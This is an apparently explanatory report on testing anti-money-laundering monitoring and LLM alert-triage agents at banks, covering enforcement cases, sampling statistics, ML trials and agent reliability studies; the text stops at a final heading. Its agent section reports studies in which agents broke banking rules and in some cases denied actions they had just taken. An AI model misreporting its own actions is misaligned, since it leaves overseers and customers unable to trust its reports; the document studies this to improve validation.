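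Bank reports can be valuable to an investigation even when they aren't the first clue. According to FinCEN, 38.8 percent of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime had links to bank filings in fiscal 2025, as did 47.6 percent in a programme against drug gangs and 15.1 percent of terrorism investigations. Investigators need to know which bank to approach before they can use a warrant, and a database of reports can reveal accounts they didn't know existed. IRS Criminal Investigation's *IRS-CI data shows BSA filings are used in nearly all its investigations* (2026) describes teams in all 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to read reports and hand out leads, and credits them with seizing assets worth $385.4 million over three years. An AI agent that triages alerts may discard such leads if it closes cases because nothing in them proves a crime.

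The United States lacks the government-wide data needed to settle the argument, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Agencies track only the results of their own investigations. The report also criticized the surveys in which FinCEN asks police how useful its data are. Only 2 to 10 percent of the people surveyed between 2018 and 2022 responded, and FinCEN had not checked whether they were typical. Satisfied users may be more likely to answer. In the latest survey, about 91 percent of some 1,400 respondents called the data valuable, and FinCEN now prints a warning about low response rates beneath the results.

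GAO recommended that the Justice Department lead work on government-wide data. The department chose a drug task force's information system for this, then closed the task force in 2025 before the work was done. The recommendation was still open when GAO last updated its page in 2026. Banks that GAO interviewed had asked for more feedback, including tips on writing better reports. In March 2025, the IRS began a programme to tell banks which of their reports had helped.

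GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4 percent of the roughly 167 million cash reports that businesses filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. The figure covers only these routine reports, although critics sometimes apply it to the whole anti-money-laundering system. The government set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never raised it for inflation. Doing so would have brought it to about $72,880 by 2023 and eliminated at least 90 percent of the reports. But a much higher threshold would also deprive investigators of some useful reports. IRS investigators found a cash report below $20,000 on the main subject in 46 percent of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025.

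### Whether the data support a verdict

Monitoring could also deter laundering without catching anyone, if criminals expect banks to notice them. *Organized crime, suspicious transaction reporting and anti-money laundering regulation* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2020) is one of the few attempts to measure this. It compares Italian provinces from 2009 to 2013, using statistical methods meant to separate the effect of reports from the tendency of provinces with more crime to generate more reports. According to Aziani and Nazzari's summary, a 1 percent rise in reports relative to the size of a province's economy was associated with a 0.31 percent fall in the laundering cases that police recorded. That is evidence of deterrence if recorded cases follow actual laundering. They may not, because police record only the laundering they find, and criminals who learn what triggers a report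 may become harder to find.

In *Money Laundering* (2006), the criminologists Michael Levi and Peter Reuter judged that the available data "weakly suggest" no major effect of the anti-money-laundering system on crime. They thought its effects on launderers' prices and methods were known only from anecdotes, although it did help investigations. With Terence Halliday, they later argued that the system cannot be evaluated properly without better data.

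They argue that more statistics would not be enough to measure how well the rules work. Calculating the share of laundering that banks catch requires knowing the total amount laundered, and Europol itself uses Reuter's phrase "mythical numbers" for many of the estimates. Calculating what the rules achieve also requires knowing how much laundering there would be without them, but almost every country has had such rules for decades, so there is little to compare with. Governments also disagree about the aim. The same system could fail to reduce drug dealing but succeed as a source of intelligence for the police.

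Other scholars draw firmer conclusions from similar evidence. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, accept that effectiveness is hard to measure but find that the system "seems far from effective" and has room to improve. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in their review *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive, although the system helps enforce the law against criminal enterprises. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarizes their answer as "Not really".

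The review's most informative finding is the lack of evidence that laundering has become more expensive. If banks made laundering much riskier, professional launderers should charge more, and researchers could see the rise in fees without knowing the total laundered. The lack of evidence could still mean that few people have looked.

Investigators dismiss most alerts, and only a minority of reports help a criminal case. On any plausible estimate, governments seize only a small share of criminal money, despite doubts about Europol's highest return. Nobody knows what share of launderers banks' systems catch, which is the number a validator most needs, and a bank cannot work out its own share from national totals.

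### How monitoring failed at three banks

Enforcement cases can show where a bank's monitoring broke down, but they are a skewed sample. Prosecutors and regulators need evidence of what a bank did wrong, such as neglected warnings or missing controls. A model that ranks launderers at the bottom of the queue leaves little evidence, so that kind of failure rarely reaches a court.

TD Bank, the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to break the rules on AML programmes and cash reports. It agreed to pay US authorities about $3 billion. The Justice Department said the bank did not automatically monitor domestic ACH transfers (electronic payments used for wages and bills), most cheques and many other types of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.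 Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

The main failure was in coverage. A validator who tested each monitoring rule only on the payments that reached it could have passed every rule. Checking whether the system received the data it needed would have revealed the gap. But the bank already knew about the problem. The Justice Department said that federal regulators and the bank's own internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring, yet it stayed "effectively static" from 2014 to 2022 while executives held the budget flat. TD Bank had critics with the expertise and independence that effective challenge requires, but they could not get the system changed.

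Bank employees also contributed to the failures. One network brought in more than $470 million, mostly in cash deposits, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 so that they would keep processing its transactions. Staff left the man who made the deposits off the legally required cash reports. In another scheme, five employees helped launderers by issuing dozens of cards, which the network used to withdraw money from cash machines in Colombia. Wider automatic monitoring might have exposed some of this, but an alert-triage agent would have made little difference, because it only reviews the alerts that the monitoring produces.

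NatWest, a large British bank, pleaded guilty in October 2021 to breaching the money-laundering regulations, and a court fined it £264.8 million that December. The Financial Conduct Authority, which brought the case, said the bank had expected a Bradford gold dealer called Fowler Oldfield to turn over £15 million a year. The dealer deposited about £365 million, or about 24 years of expected turnover, including about £264 million in cash.

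NatWest's monitoring system recorded some cash deposits as cheques, which carry a lower laundering risk, so the stricter checks for cash did not apply. The error affected many customers besides Fowler Oldfield. Staff who handled the cash noticed its musty smell, the large numbers of Scottish banknotes arriving at branches in England, and the odd behaviour of the people who brought it in. They reported their suspicions to the bank's investigators, who took no appropriate action.

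NatWest's monitoring rules may have been sound, but the system received mislabelled deposits. A validator who tested the rules with correctly labelled deposits would have missed the error. Tracing a sample of deposits from the branch counter into the monitoring system would have caught it, and a thorough validation under SR 11-7 would have included such a check. Correct labels would probably have produced more alerts, but these would have gone to investigators who had already failed to act on reports from their own colleagues, the type of report that Redhead's interviewees rated most highly. Validation would therefore have fixed the labelling but not the investigators' failure to act, which was the more serious problem.

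In July 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority fined Barclays £39.3 million over its handling of Stunt & Co, a customer that had received £46.8 million from Fowler Oldfield in just over a year. Law enforcement had told Barclays about suspected laundering through Fowler Oldfield, and the bank had learned that police had raided both firms, but it did not properly reconsider the risk. It reviewed its exposure to the two firms only after it heard that the regulator had decided to prosecute NatWest.

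Barclays staff received warnings about this customer, including one from the police, and did not reassess the customer. Validating the bank's monitoring software would not have helped. A bank that relies on an alert-triage agent could repeat this failure, because the agent will recommend closing an alert on such a customer if nobody has put the police warning in the records it reads.

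## Why a monitoring system's accuracy is hard to check

A reviewer could have found TD Bank's unmonitored payments and NatWest's mislabelled cash by comparing two sets of each bank's own records. When a system's data are complete and its rules run as written, it is much harder to find out how many launderers the system misses. The bank seldom learns whom it overlooked, so its validators have to rely on samples, investigators' opinions and simulations.

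### What validators can check

Validators start with the data. If a bank's payment systems handled 1,000,000 wire transfers in March and its monitoring system received 940,000, someone has to explain the missing 60,000. Stout, an advisory firm, wants banks to reconcile the data feeds from every channel, including cards, wire transfers and trade finance. Validators can also trace individual transactions from the branch into the monitoring system to check whether a cash deposit is recorded there as cash. These checks have definite answers because the bank holds both sets of records.

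Validators also check whether the rules cover the ways this bank's customers could launder money. The bank lists those methods and matches each one to a scenario, meaning a rule or group of rules designed to detect it. A bank with many importing customers but no scenario for trade payments has a gap. Staff can enter invented transactions, such as five cash deposits of $9,500 in a test account, and see whether the right scenario raises an alert. If it does, the rule works as written, though launderers may not behave as its author expected.

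Most rules have a threshold, which banks test by sampling on both sides. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes this as the traditional way to tune thresholds, which do not adjust themselves. In above-the-line testing, reviewers check whether alerts were worth an investigator's time. In below-the-line testing, according to Sardine, which sells fraud-detection software, they check whether any transactions that just missed the threshold should have raised an alert.

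Suppose a rule flags cash deposits of $7,000 or more. Reviewers pull 400 deposits between $6,500 and $7,000 and judge nine of them suspicious. The bank should probably lower the cut-off to $6,500 and then test below the new line. If the reviewers had instead found nothing suspicious, and alerts between $7,000 and $7,500 rarely led to a report, the bank would have a case for raising the cut-off.

A lower cut-off means more alerts to review, so examiners test transactions above and below it themselves. Regulators have taken enforcement action against institutions that let staffing levels determine the test results, according to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019).

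### New York's testing duty and the withdrawn federal statement

New York's Department of Financial Services made such tests a legal duty in Part 504 of the state's banking regulations, which it adopted in 2016 and which took effect on 1 January 2017. Institutions must test their monitoring from end to end, before and after they put it into use. According to Recor's *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (2021), the tests cover, where relevant, governance, data mapping, transaction coding, scenario logic, model validation, and the system's inputs and output. Institutions must also document their scenarios, assumptions and thresholds, and set out how staff will investigate alerts. Skadden's *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* (2016) adds that the rule covers remediation when an institution finds something that needs material improvement.

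According to Standard Chartered's *New York State DFS Rule 504* (2017), the board or senior officers must sign and file a yearly finding that they have taken all necessary steps to confirm that the firm complies with the rule. The first was due on 15 April 2018 (Arnold & Porter, *NYDFS Issues FAQs on Its New AML Regulation*, 2017). The rule requires a programme that is "reasonably designed", so a director can sign honestly without knowing whether the system catches 80 percent of launderers or 8 percent. The signing requirement is more useful against known faults, because a director who has read about an unmonitored payment type will hesitate to sign.

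Other supervisors ask for similar tests. In *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) asks for end-to-end testing before and after implementation, and a review of the monitoring programme at least once a year.

US federal supervisors took a softer approach. The *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), issued by the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, left each bank to decide which of its AML systems were models. The agencies gave two examples of systems that probably were not models: simple tools that flag a single factor, such as cash above a set value, and systems that add up cash transactions for routine reports. Whether or not a bank classed its automated monitoring as a model, the agencies considered it prudent to test the criteria and thresholds periodically and to have someone independent validate the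 methodology and effectiveness.

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies also acknowledged that AML models are unusual. Banks want them to miss as little as possible, even if that means more alerts, and may need to change them quickly. The agencies accepted that banks might need other testing techniques because of a "lack of information about realized outcomes", which leaves little data for outcomes analysis.

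The statement did not have the force of law, but Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* warned that a regulator could easily find that untested monitoring breached the binding rules, which require AML systems to be reasonably designed.

The agencies withdrew the statement in April 2026 but kept some of its flexibility in general terms. Under SR 26-2, a bank's approach to outcomes analysis depends partly on the data available. Because the definition of a model is now narrower, Stout concludes that basic rule-based alert thresholds may no longer count as models and may not need full model risk management. It advises banks to reconsider which AML systems belong in their model inventory and to document their reasons.

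Single-factor rules were probably outside the definition already, so the change matters mostly for rules that combine several factors, such as one that flags deposits of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 in fifteen days. The practical effect may be small, because in 2021 the agencies already allowed a compliance department to oversee its own AML systems without a separate model risk team. A bank that removes these rules from its model inventory also still has to test them under the FFIEC's manual, and New York's testing duty applies to the whole monitoring programme.

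### Why a random sample rarely finds the missed cases

If a bank processes ten million transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit, a monitoring system with a sensitivity of 80 percent flags 800 of the illicit ones. If its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, it also flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 legitimate ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is then 800 / (800 + 99,990), or about 0.8 percent, and investigators see about 125 false alerts for each true one. This happens because the base rate, the share of all transactions that are illicit, is so low that even a small error rate on legitimate transactions produces far more false alerts than true ones.

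The 200 missed cases are among about 9.9 million transactions that raised no alert, so reviewers who picked unflagged transactions at random would have to check about 49,500 to expect to find one missed case. At ten minutes each, this would take one person more than four years, with a 37 percent chance of finding none.

Finding a single case would give reviewers little information about the total. If the system had missed 400 cases instead of 200, the same sample would contain two on average, but it could easily contain one or three by chance. To estimate the number of missed cases to within about half of its true value, reviewers would need to find around 16, which takes a sample of nearly 800,000. Second reviews of closed alerts can use much smaller samples because illicit transactions are far more common among alerts, making up one in 126 in this example.

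Nobody knows the real base rate. *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub, used 0.04 percent for a simulation, based on expert opinion and existing statistics. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) gives about 0.1 percent for an artificial data set and finds similar estimates in the literature. The table applies the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate to each figure.

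| Illicit transactions in ten million | Precision | Random sample needed to expect one missed case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.01%) | 0.8% | 49,500 |
| 4,000 (0.04%) | 3.1% | 12,400 |
| 10,000 (0.1%) | 7.4% | 4,900 |

A bank cannot tell from its alerts how many illicit transactions its monitoring system misses. If there are 4,000 illicit transactions and the system's sensitivity is 80 percent, it produces 3,200 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, and misses 800 illicit transactions. With 10,000 illicit transactions and a sensitivity of 32 percent, it would produce practically the same numbers of alerts but miss 6,800. Even a bank that knew which of its alerts were correct would therefore know the system's precision but not its sensitivity.

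Below-the-line testing is affordable because illicit transactions are probably more common near a cut-off. If 40 of the 200 missed cases are among the 20,000 transactions just below one, that is one in 500, and a sample of 1,500 should contain about three. The test gives no information about the other 160, which might be payments between shell companies in amounts and patterns that no rule examines, and so not close to any threshold. Sardine calls below-the-line testing the only test of what a monitoring programme misses, but a clean result supports only the cut-off tested. A bank would also need some wider random sampling, even though each case found this way would be expensive.

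### Suspicion is not a verdict

Reviewers usually cannot recognize laundering when they see it, although these calculations assume they can. A reviewer sees that a customer's payments don't fit his declared business, and the bank reports that suspicion. Court verdicts are too few and too late to help much, and Redhead found that the authorities receiving the reports give banks little feedback on how useful they are.

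A label is the answer attached to a past transaction, such as "laundering" or "legitimate". People use labels to test models, and machine-learning systems learn from them. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) points out that, unlike in other financial fraud, a bank rarely finds out whether a laundering suspect is guilty.

Card fraud monitoring is easier to check than laundering monitoring because victims report the fraud. A cardholder who finds a charge she did not make will call the bank to get her money back, usually within weeks. Her complaint gives the bank a label for a payment that its system let through. Some cardholders overlook small charges and others dispute purchases they made, so the labels contain errors, but the bank can still estimate how much fraud it misses. Laundering monitors lack such labels because the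 sender and the receiver both want the payment to pass unnoticed.

Labels taken from reports include the investigators' mistakes. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) cites research in which experienced AML professionals judged risk no better than novices when measured against court outcomes. Labels from banks that file defensively also reflect the banks' fear of a fine.

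Past alerts also distort the data used to train and test a model. Suppose a bank has rules for cash but none for payments between shell companies, and its investigators have filed 600 reports, all about cash. A machine-learning model trained on these records learns that cash is suspicious. It also learns that payments between shell companies are legitimate, because all of them have that label in the data. The model then does very well on reports held back from training, because those are about cash too. This usual out-of-sample test cannot reveal the error, because the test data contains the same mistake.

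Labels also depend on how much the institution was investigating at the time. In the Norwegian insurance data that Goldar and colleagues used, the number of investigated claims varied over the years, perhaps because of staffing or pressure from regulators. A model could learn to recognize periods with many investigations instead of suspicious claims, so the researchers removed some legitimate claims from periods with few investigations to balance the dates. Adjustments like this can't identify launderers whom nobody investigated.

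In the simulation in *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a study of a real-time laundering detector, only 14.5 percent of criminal payments receive a confirmed label, by design. If a detector flags 100 payments and 60 are criminal, about nine of those 60 would have a confirmed label. Judged by those labels, the detector would appear to be wrong about 91 times, when it was wrong 40 times. Payments from the more evasive schemes are also confirmed about half as often as those from standard ones. A detector that specializes in evasive schemes could therefore score below one that finds only the obvious cases, and a bank that chose by score would buy the wrong one.

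### Trials of machine learning on real records

Jullum and colleagues ran one of the first large published trials, which is now mainly of historical interest because its data are a decade old. They worked with DNB, Norway's largest bank, which employed two of them. They used alerted transactions from April 2014 to December 2016 and a random sample of transactions that had raised no alert. Their model combined many small decision trees and used about 1,100 variables, including the customer's age group, industry and transactions over the previous two months. They trained it on data up to June 2016 and tested it on the following six months.

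The test set contained 4,967 transactions. DNB's rules had flagged 2,557 of them, and the bank had reported 147 of those to the authorities. The model ranked all 4,967 by the probability that the bank would report them. Investigators working down the ranking would have found 95 percent of the reported transactions while checking 36 percent fewer transactions than under the existing system. They would have found 80 percent while checking 51 percent fewer.

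The saving requires missing about seven of the 147 transactions that DNB's own investigators had thought worth reporting if the model is set to find 95 percent of them, and about 29 if it is set to find 80 percent. The trial also could not have shown that the model catches more laundering than the rules, because Jullum and colleagues counted only the bank's own reports as correct. If the model ranked a launderer highly whom the rules had missed, they counted this as an error.

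Replacing the rules entirely with the model could produce many more alerts than the test suggests. The test set contained only 2,410 ordinary transactions, whereas a large bank handles millions. If the model flagged one ordinary transaction in a thousand, ten million would produce 10,000 extra alerts, about four times the number in the test set. A sample of 2,410 is too small to rule out that rate. The saving is much more certain if the bank keeps its rules and uses the model to rank the alerts they produce, because the model would then process no ordinary transactions. The saving at the same cut-off would be at least 36 percent.

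Jullum and colleagues also found that their model became clearly worse at picking out reported transactions when they trained it without the alerts that investigators had dismissed. Banks that delete these alerts therefore lose useful data, even though some of the dismissals are mistakes.

Goldar and colleagues applied similar methods to insurance, where a criminal might insure a stolen car, report it damaged and receive clean money. Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer, provided about 2.5 million legitimate claims from 2020 to 2025, and 148 that it had refused and reported for suspected laundering. It also provided more than 3,000 claims that it had investigated only for fraud. Adding the fraud cases to the training data improved the results substantially. The best model ranked nearly two-thirds of the laundering cases in the top 2 to 6 percent of claims, averaged over several cut-offs.

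If the same ranking held for all 2.5 million claims, staff would have to review 100,000 of them, or 4 percent, to find about 100 suspected launderers. Fremtind currently settles 99.9 percent of claims without an investigation, so these reviews would have to be fairly quick. The labels are still suspicions, but unlike a bank, an insurer that also suspects fraud can refuse to pay, even if no court rules on the laundering.

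The best-known commercial figures come from the companies involved. When Google launched an AML product for banks in 2023, it said that HSBC had found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity with it, while the number of alerts fell by more than 60 percent. Together, those changes would make each alert at least five to ten times as likely to be useful. But Google was advertising the product, and the announcement did not include a study that outsiders could check. The bank's own investigators presumably did the confirming, so these figures have the same weakness as DNB's reports.

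A bank can get more reliable evidence by running its old and new systems side by side, which shows whether the new one is better but not whether either is good. The number of launderers is unknown, but it is the same for both systems, so it cancels out of the comparison. If the old rules find 600 cases and the new model finds 800, the model's sensitivity is a third higher, however many launderers there are. Investigators should review both sets of alerts without knowing which system raised them, and take particular care with alerts that only one system raised.

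A bank can estimate the total number of cases from the overlap between the two systems, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one system finds 600 cases, the other finds 800, and 480 appear in both lists, the estimate is 600 × 800 / 480, or 1,000. This works only if the systems find and miss cases independently. A model trained on the old rules' alerts will tend to find the same launderers as the rules and miss the same ones. If that raised the overlap to 580, the estimate would drop to about 830, and the bank would underestimate how many cases it was missing.

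### What simulated data can establish

Simulations remove the label problem because the researchers plant the crime themselves and know where it is. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated payments between people and businesses in several countries and added two kinds of laundering. One passed money through layers of accounts at different institutions, and the other was structuring, called smurfing in the project. According to BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the data covered six countries, 29 institutions and more than 155,000 accounts.

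When each institution monitored only its own data, fixed rules found at most 25 percent of the launderers and machine-learning models found more than twice as many. The best model, which analysed the network of who paid whom, found about 80 percent when it had data on payments across borders. The project's headline claim is that detection improved threefold and false positives fell by up to 80 percent. That claim compares machine learning on pooled, privacy-protected data with rules at separate institutions, so the gains came partly from sharing data and not only from better software. A single bank that replaced its rules with machine learning could expect at most the smaller gain measured when institutions used only their own data.

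Even the smaller gain depends on how the researchers built the test. They made every smurfing payment avoid a reporting threshold and gave the models a variable that measures the distance to such thresholds. They also assumed that laundering patterns stayed the same over time and that no data were missing, whereas at TD Bank most of the transaction volume never reached the monitoring system. The low score for rules may reflect the particular rules the project wrote as much as rules in general.

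BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025), a joint project with the Bank of England, tested whether the operator of a payment system could help banks find criminals. Its data contained 1.8 million artificial accounts at eight invented banks and 308 million transactions over a year. The team planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. The banks' benchmark already used machine learning, so Hertha did not test against rule-based monitoring.

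Each system flagged the riskiest 1 percent of accounts, which was also about the share of accounts that were criminal:

| Share of criminal accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme seen in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Types of scheme not seen in training | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

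The drop from 52 to 33 percent is probably the most useful result for a validator. Someone who tested the banks' systems only on familiar schemes would have overestimated how well they find unfamiliar ones, even though the same team had designed both. Criminals who adapt to a bank's controls could cause a larger drop.

Hertha also tested unsupervised models, which look for anything unusual and need no labels. On the payment system's data, they found only 6 percent of the criminal accounts, compared with 39 percent for models trained on labelled examples. Of the accounts the unsupervised models flagged, 92 to 95 percent were innocent. Hertha's labels were perfect, so models trained on labels would probably have a smaller advantage at a real bank with doubtful labels.

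Simulated data are good for comparing methods on equal terms and for ruling some out. If a detector cannot find schemes that its own developers planted, no bank should expect it to find real ones. Researchers can also make simulated data worse to see how a method responds. *AMLgentex* (2025), a simulation framework, lets them add labelling errors, for example by mislabelling accounts near a launderer's.

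A simulation cannot show what share of real laundering a bank would catch, because it cannot establish how often real launderers behave like the planted ones. Planted crime may also be easier to detect than real crime. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) warns that adding laundering patterns to finished data can bias detection, so its tests include data without such additions. *KONTOGRAPH*, in which the same person wrote the simulator and the detector, acknowledges that its planted schemes may be easier to separate from normal payments than real ones. Its test set contained only 44 confirmed criminal payments, too few to rank models with close scores.

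The BIS Innovation Hub says it is hard to set an objective real-world benchmark for Hertha's detection rates, because most financial crime is never found. After Aurora, it called for large pilots on real payments, run in parallel with banks' existing monitoring. In July 2025, its *Project Aurora* page listed real-world trials among the plans for the next phase. Such pilots would show how the software handles missing fields and badly coded payments. But the payments would not be labelled as criminal or legitimate, so investigators would again have to decide which alerts were right.

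## Whether an agent can be tested the way a model is

Both the alert-triage agent and the monitoring system that feeds it are hard to test because the bank rarely learns whether a customer it cleared was laundering money. An agent is also harder to test than a credit score, which depends only on the data the bank enters and stays the same until the bank changes the formula. An agent may decide differently when given the same alert again. It also chooses how to work through the evidence, and it usually runs on a language model that another company owns and can replace.

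### The same alert can get different decisions

A lending formula gives the same score every time it is run on the same applicant's data, so a validator needs to run it only once per applicant. Language models can choose words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Even at a temperature of zero, the output can vary because tiny rounding differences depend on what else the server is processing. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) measured this variation on finance tasks. At temperature zero, some models repeated their output exactly every time, but one with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did so only 12.5 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, models still wrote identical database queries, but their answers to questions about retrieved documents, a task closer to alert triage, matched only 25 to 75 percent of the time.

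A bank should care more about whether an agent's decision changes between runs than whether its wording does, since two differently worded write-ups can recommend the same thing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. For each task they took the share of successful runs, p, and calculated (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They averaged this over the tasks to get a consistency score.

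Two agents that each handle 60 percent of alerts correctly can differ in consistency. One might get the same 60 of 100 alerts right on every run, which gives it a consistency of 1, while the other has a 60 percent chance of getting each alert right, which gives it a consistency of 0.04. A bank can look for the kinds of alert the first agent gets wrong and send those to its staff, but the second agent's errors have no such pattern.

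Consistency was low for all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on the customer service benchmark and barely visible on GAIA. Neither benchmark involves financial crime, and the newest models in the study are from mid-2026, so a bank would have to measure its own agent.

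A fairly simple remedy is for a validator to run every test alert several times. In daily use, the bank can also run the agent three times on each alert and send the alert to an investigator if the results differ. This triples the computing cost and doesn't catch a mistake the agent makes all three times.

### Routes nobody listed in advance

A credit-scoring model can only return a number within a known range. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) gave agents in a simulated bank six tools for looking things up and 13 for changing something, such as refunding a fee or executing a transfer. Five calls to these tools can form almost 2.5 million sequences, before counting what the agent writes in each call. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, so an agent may not repeat the sequence a validator checked.

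No one can test every route an agent might take, so Huyut listed what the agents must never do and had ordinary code check the log of their actions. The rules came from a bank manual that mostly paraphrased EU law. An agent broke them if, for example, it acted before verifying the customer's identity, sent money to someone on a screening list, or hinted to the customer that the bank had reported him. The simulated bank never blocked a forbidden action. Four language models each worked through 156 cases in five set-ups, for a total of 3,120 episodes, and broke a rule in 287, about 9 percent. They never broke the identity rule. Most of the failures involved counting days, such as the 14 days a customer has to withdraw from a loan.

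In 26 percent of the violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Typically it processed a loan withdrawal after the deadline, then replied that the deadline had passed and it could not process the withdrawal. A reviewer reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The exact share is uncertain, because two language models judged the messages and a scripted customer reply may have prompted the denials. In alert triage, a validator should read the agent's log as well as its half-page recommendation, since an agent can write that it checked last December's deposits without having opened them.

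Checking only whether the agent reached the right answer would also miss compliance failures. Huyut cites CXBench, a 2026 benchmark of regulated customer service, in which 80.1 percent of the runs that reached the right outcome followed a non-compliant process.

The more steps an agent takes, the more likely it is to make an error. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of making no errors is 96 percent over four steps, 82 percent over 20 and 67 percent over 40. To complete 20 steps without an error 99 percent of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.95 percent of the time.

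This arithmetic overstates the risk of failure where a step matters little or the agent notices its mistake and tries again, and understates it where one error makes the next more likely. In one of Huyut's set-ups, agents that had to search for the relevant policy broke a rule in 17.1 percent of the episodes in which the search missed the right section, compared with 10.3 percent when it succeeded. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of agents that triage cybersecurity alerts, likewise associates dismissed attacks with investigations that retrieved no records. A bank can therefore test the search step separately, and set its software to block the closing of any alert until the agent has retrieved the account history.

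### A model the bank neither controls nor sees into

A bank decides when to change its own credit formula, but a vendor can change the language model behind an agent at any time. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles failed payments. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the agent's assurance record lapses until the bank retests the agent.

A newer model does not reliably make a better agent. Huyut tested DeepSeek's V4 Flash and its successor, V4.1 Flash. When the agent chose its own next step with the whole manual in view, the newer model handled 88.5 percent of cases correctly and the older one 84.6 percent. When a second copy of the model reviewed each action, the older one did better, with 92.9 percent against 89.7. With 156 cases in each test, gaps this small could be chance, but the results give a bank no reason to assume that an upgrade will improve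 its particular agent.

The software around the model, called the harness, matters too. It controls the information that reaches the model, the tools available to it and any review of its actions. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash Next handled 93.6 percent of cases correctly with the reviewer, the highest of the four models, and 82.1 percent when it had to search for the policy, the lowest. The harness made no detectable difference for V4.1 Flash.

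Huyut concludes that a bank should validate the model and its harness as a pair. The evidence is suggestive, since the test of whether harnesses affect models differently narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07). Huyut also cites Gringras's earlier 2026 study of six models, in which the harness explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in safety scores. But a bank runs one model in one harness, so it can learn little about its own system from an average over six models.

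A bank can avoid surprise updates by downloading a model and running it on its own computers. Huyut chose models of this kind because data rules stop some banks from using foreign services. He used moderately sized models with their reasoning mode switched off, so stronger models might count days correctly.

A bank cannot tell from a model's files why the model treats one fact as more important than another, and a bank that rents a model does not have the files. Rabanser and colleagues point out that vendors withhold the internal values from which a researcher could estimate how sure a model is, so a bank can only ask the agent. They asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each task and judged the ratings on calibration and discrimination. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual results, has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, whether the agent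 is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong, improved on customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.

For alert triage, discrimination (whether the agent reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong) matters more than calibration. An agent that is right on 80 percent of alerts and reports 80 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings do not help the bank choose which alerts to check. A rule such as "escalate whenever confidence is below 70 percent" would send none of the agent's mistakes to a person.

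### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

If an agent fails at a rate p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. For small p, this limit is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. A bank therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher. If one trial fails, the bank needs about 47,400 trials in total to support the same claim.

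A bank whose agent closes 100,000 alerts a year would still wrongly close up to ten at that rate.

Smaller tests support much weaker claims than they seem to. In Huyut's study, some rules required the agent to act in a set order, such as screening a payee before sending money. Under three of the five harnesses, the agent never broke these rules in 144 episodes. That result rules out only failure rates above about 2 percent, and the true limit is higher because the four models worked on the same cases, so the episodes were not independent.

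Repeating old cases does not solve the problem. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 alerts 30 times each and finds no mistakes in the 30,000 runs. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same alert, the bank has in effect run only 1,000 trials, and the upper limit on the agent's error rate is 0.3 percent. Repeats only show whether the agent is consistent, so the bank needs new alerts to measure how often it is right. Hsu and colleagues list the number of repeats an agent needs as an open question.

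How long testing takes depends on whether code or a person checks the results. Code can quickly check 30,000 logs for a forbidden transfer. If a person needs ten minutes to judge whether each alert deserved closing, 30,000 alerts take 5,000 hours, more than two and a half years of one reviewer's work. A bank could thus show that its agent almost never takes a forbidden action, but not that it almost never misjudges a launderer.

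Catching a bad agent takes a much smaller sample. An agent that fails 9 percent of the time, as Huyut's did on average, has less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 50 independent cases without a mistake. A validator can therefore start with a few dozen difficult alerts and pay for large samples only for agents that pass.

### Recording what the tests support

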